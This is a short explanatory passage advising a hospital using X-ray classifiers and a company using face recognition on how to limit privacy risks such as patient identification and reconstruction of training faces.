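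For a hospital that wants to classify X-rays by diagnosis, the main danger is that someone identifies a patient's record. The hospital should compare networks of several sizes and choose the smallest that diagnoses well enough. This may not reduce accuracy, since Knolle and colleagues' largest networks were less accurate on CheXpert than the smaller ones and exposed more patients. The hospital can then start from a public network, apply differential privacy to each patient's whole set of scans, and check the most unusual patients separately.

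For a company that uses face recognition, the main danger is that an attacker could reconstruct a recognisable likeness of someone in the training data. Neither a smaller network nor differential privacy reliably prevents this. Training methods such as TL-DMI lower the risk but also reduce accuracy somewhat, and attacks on models trained this way are still improving. The company's most important decision is whether anyone outside it needs the model's weights.
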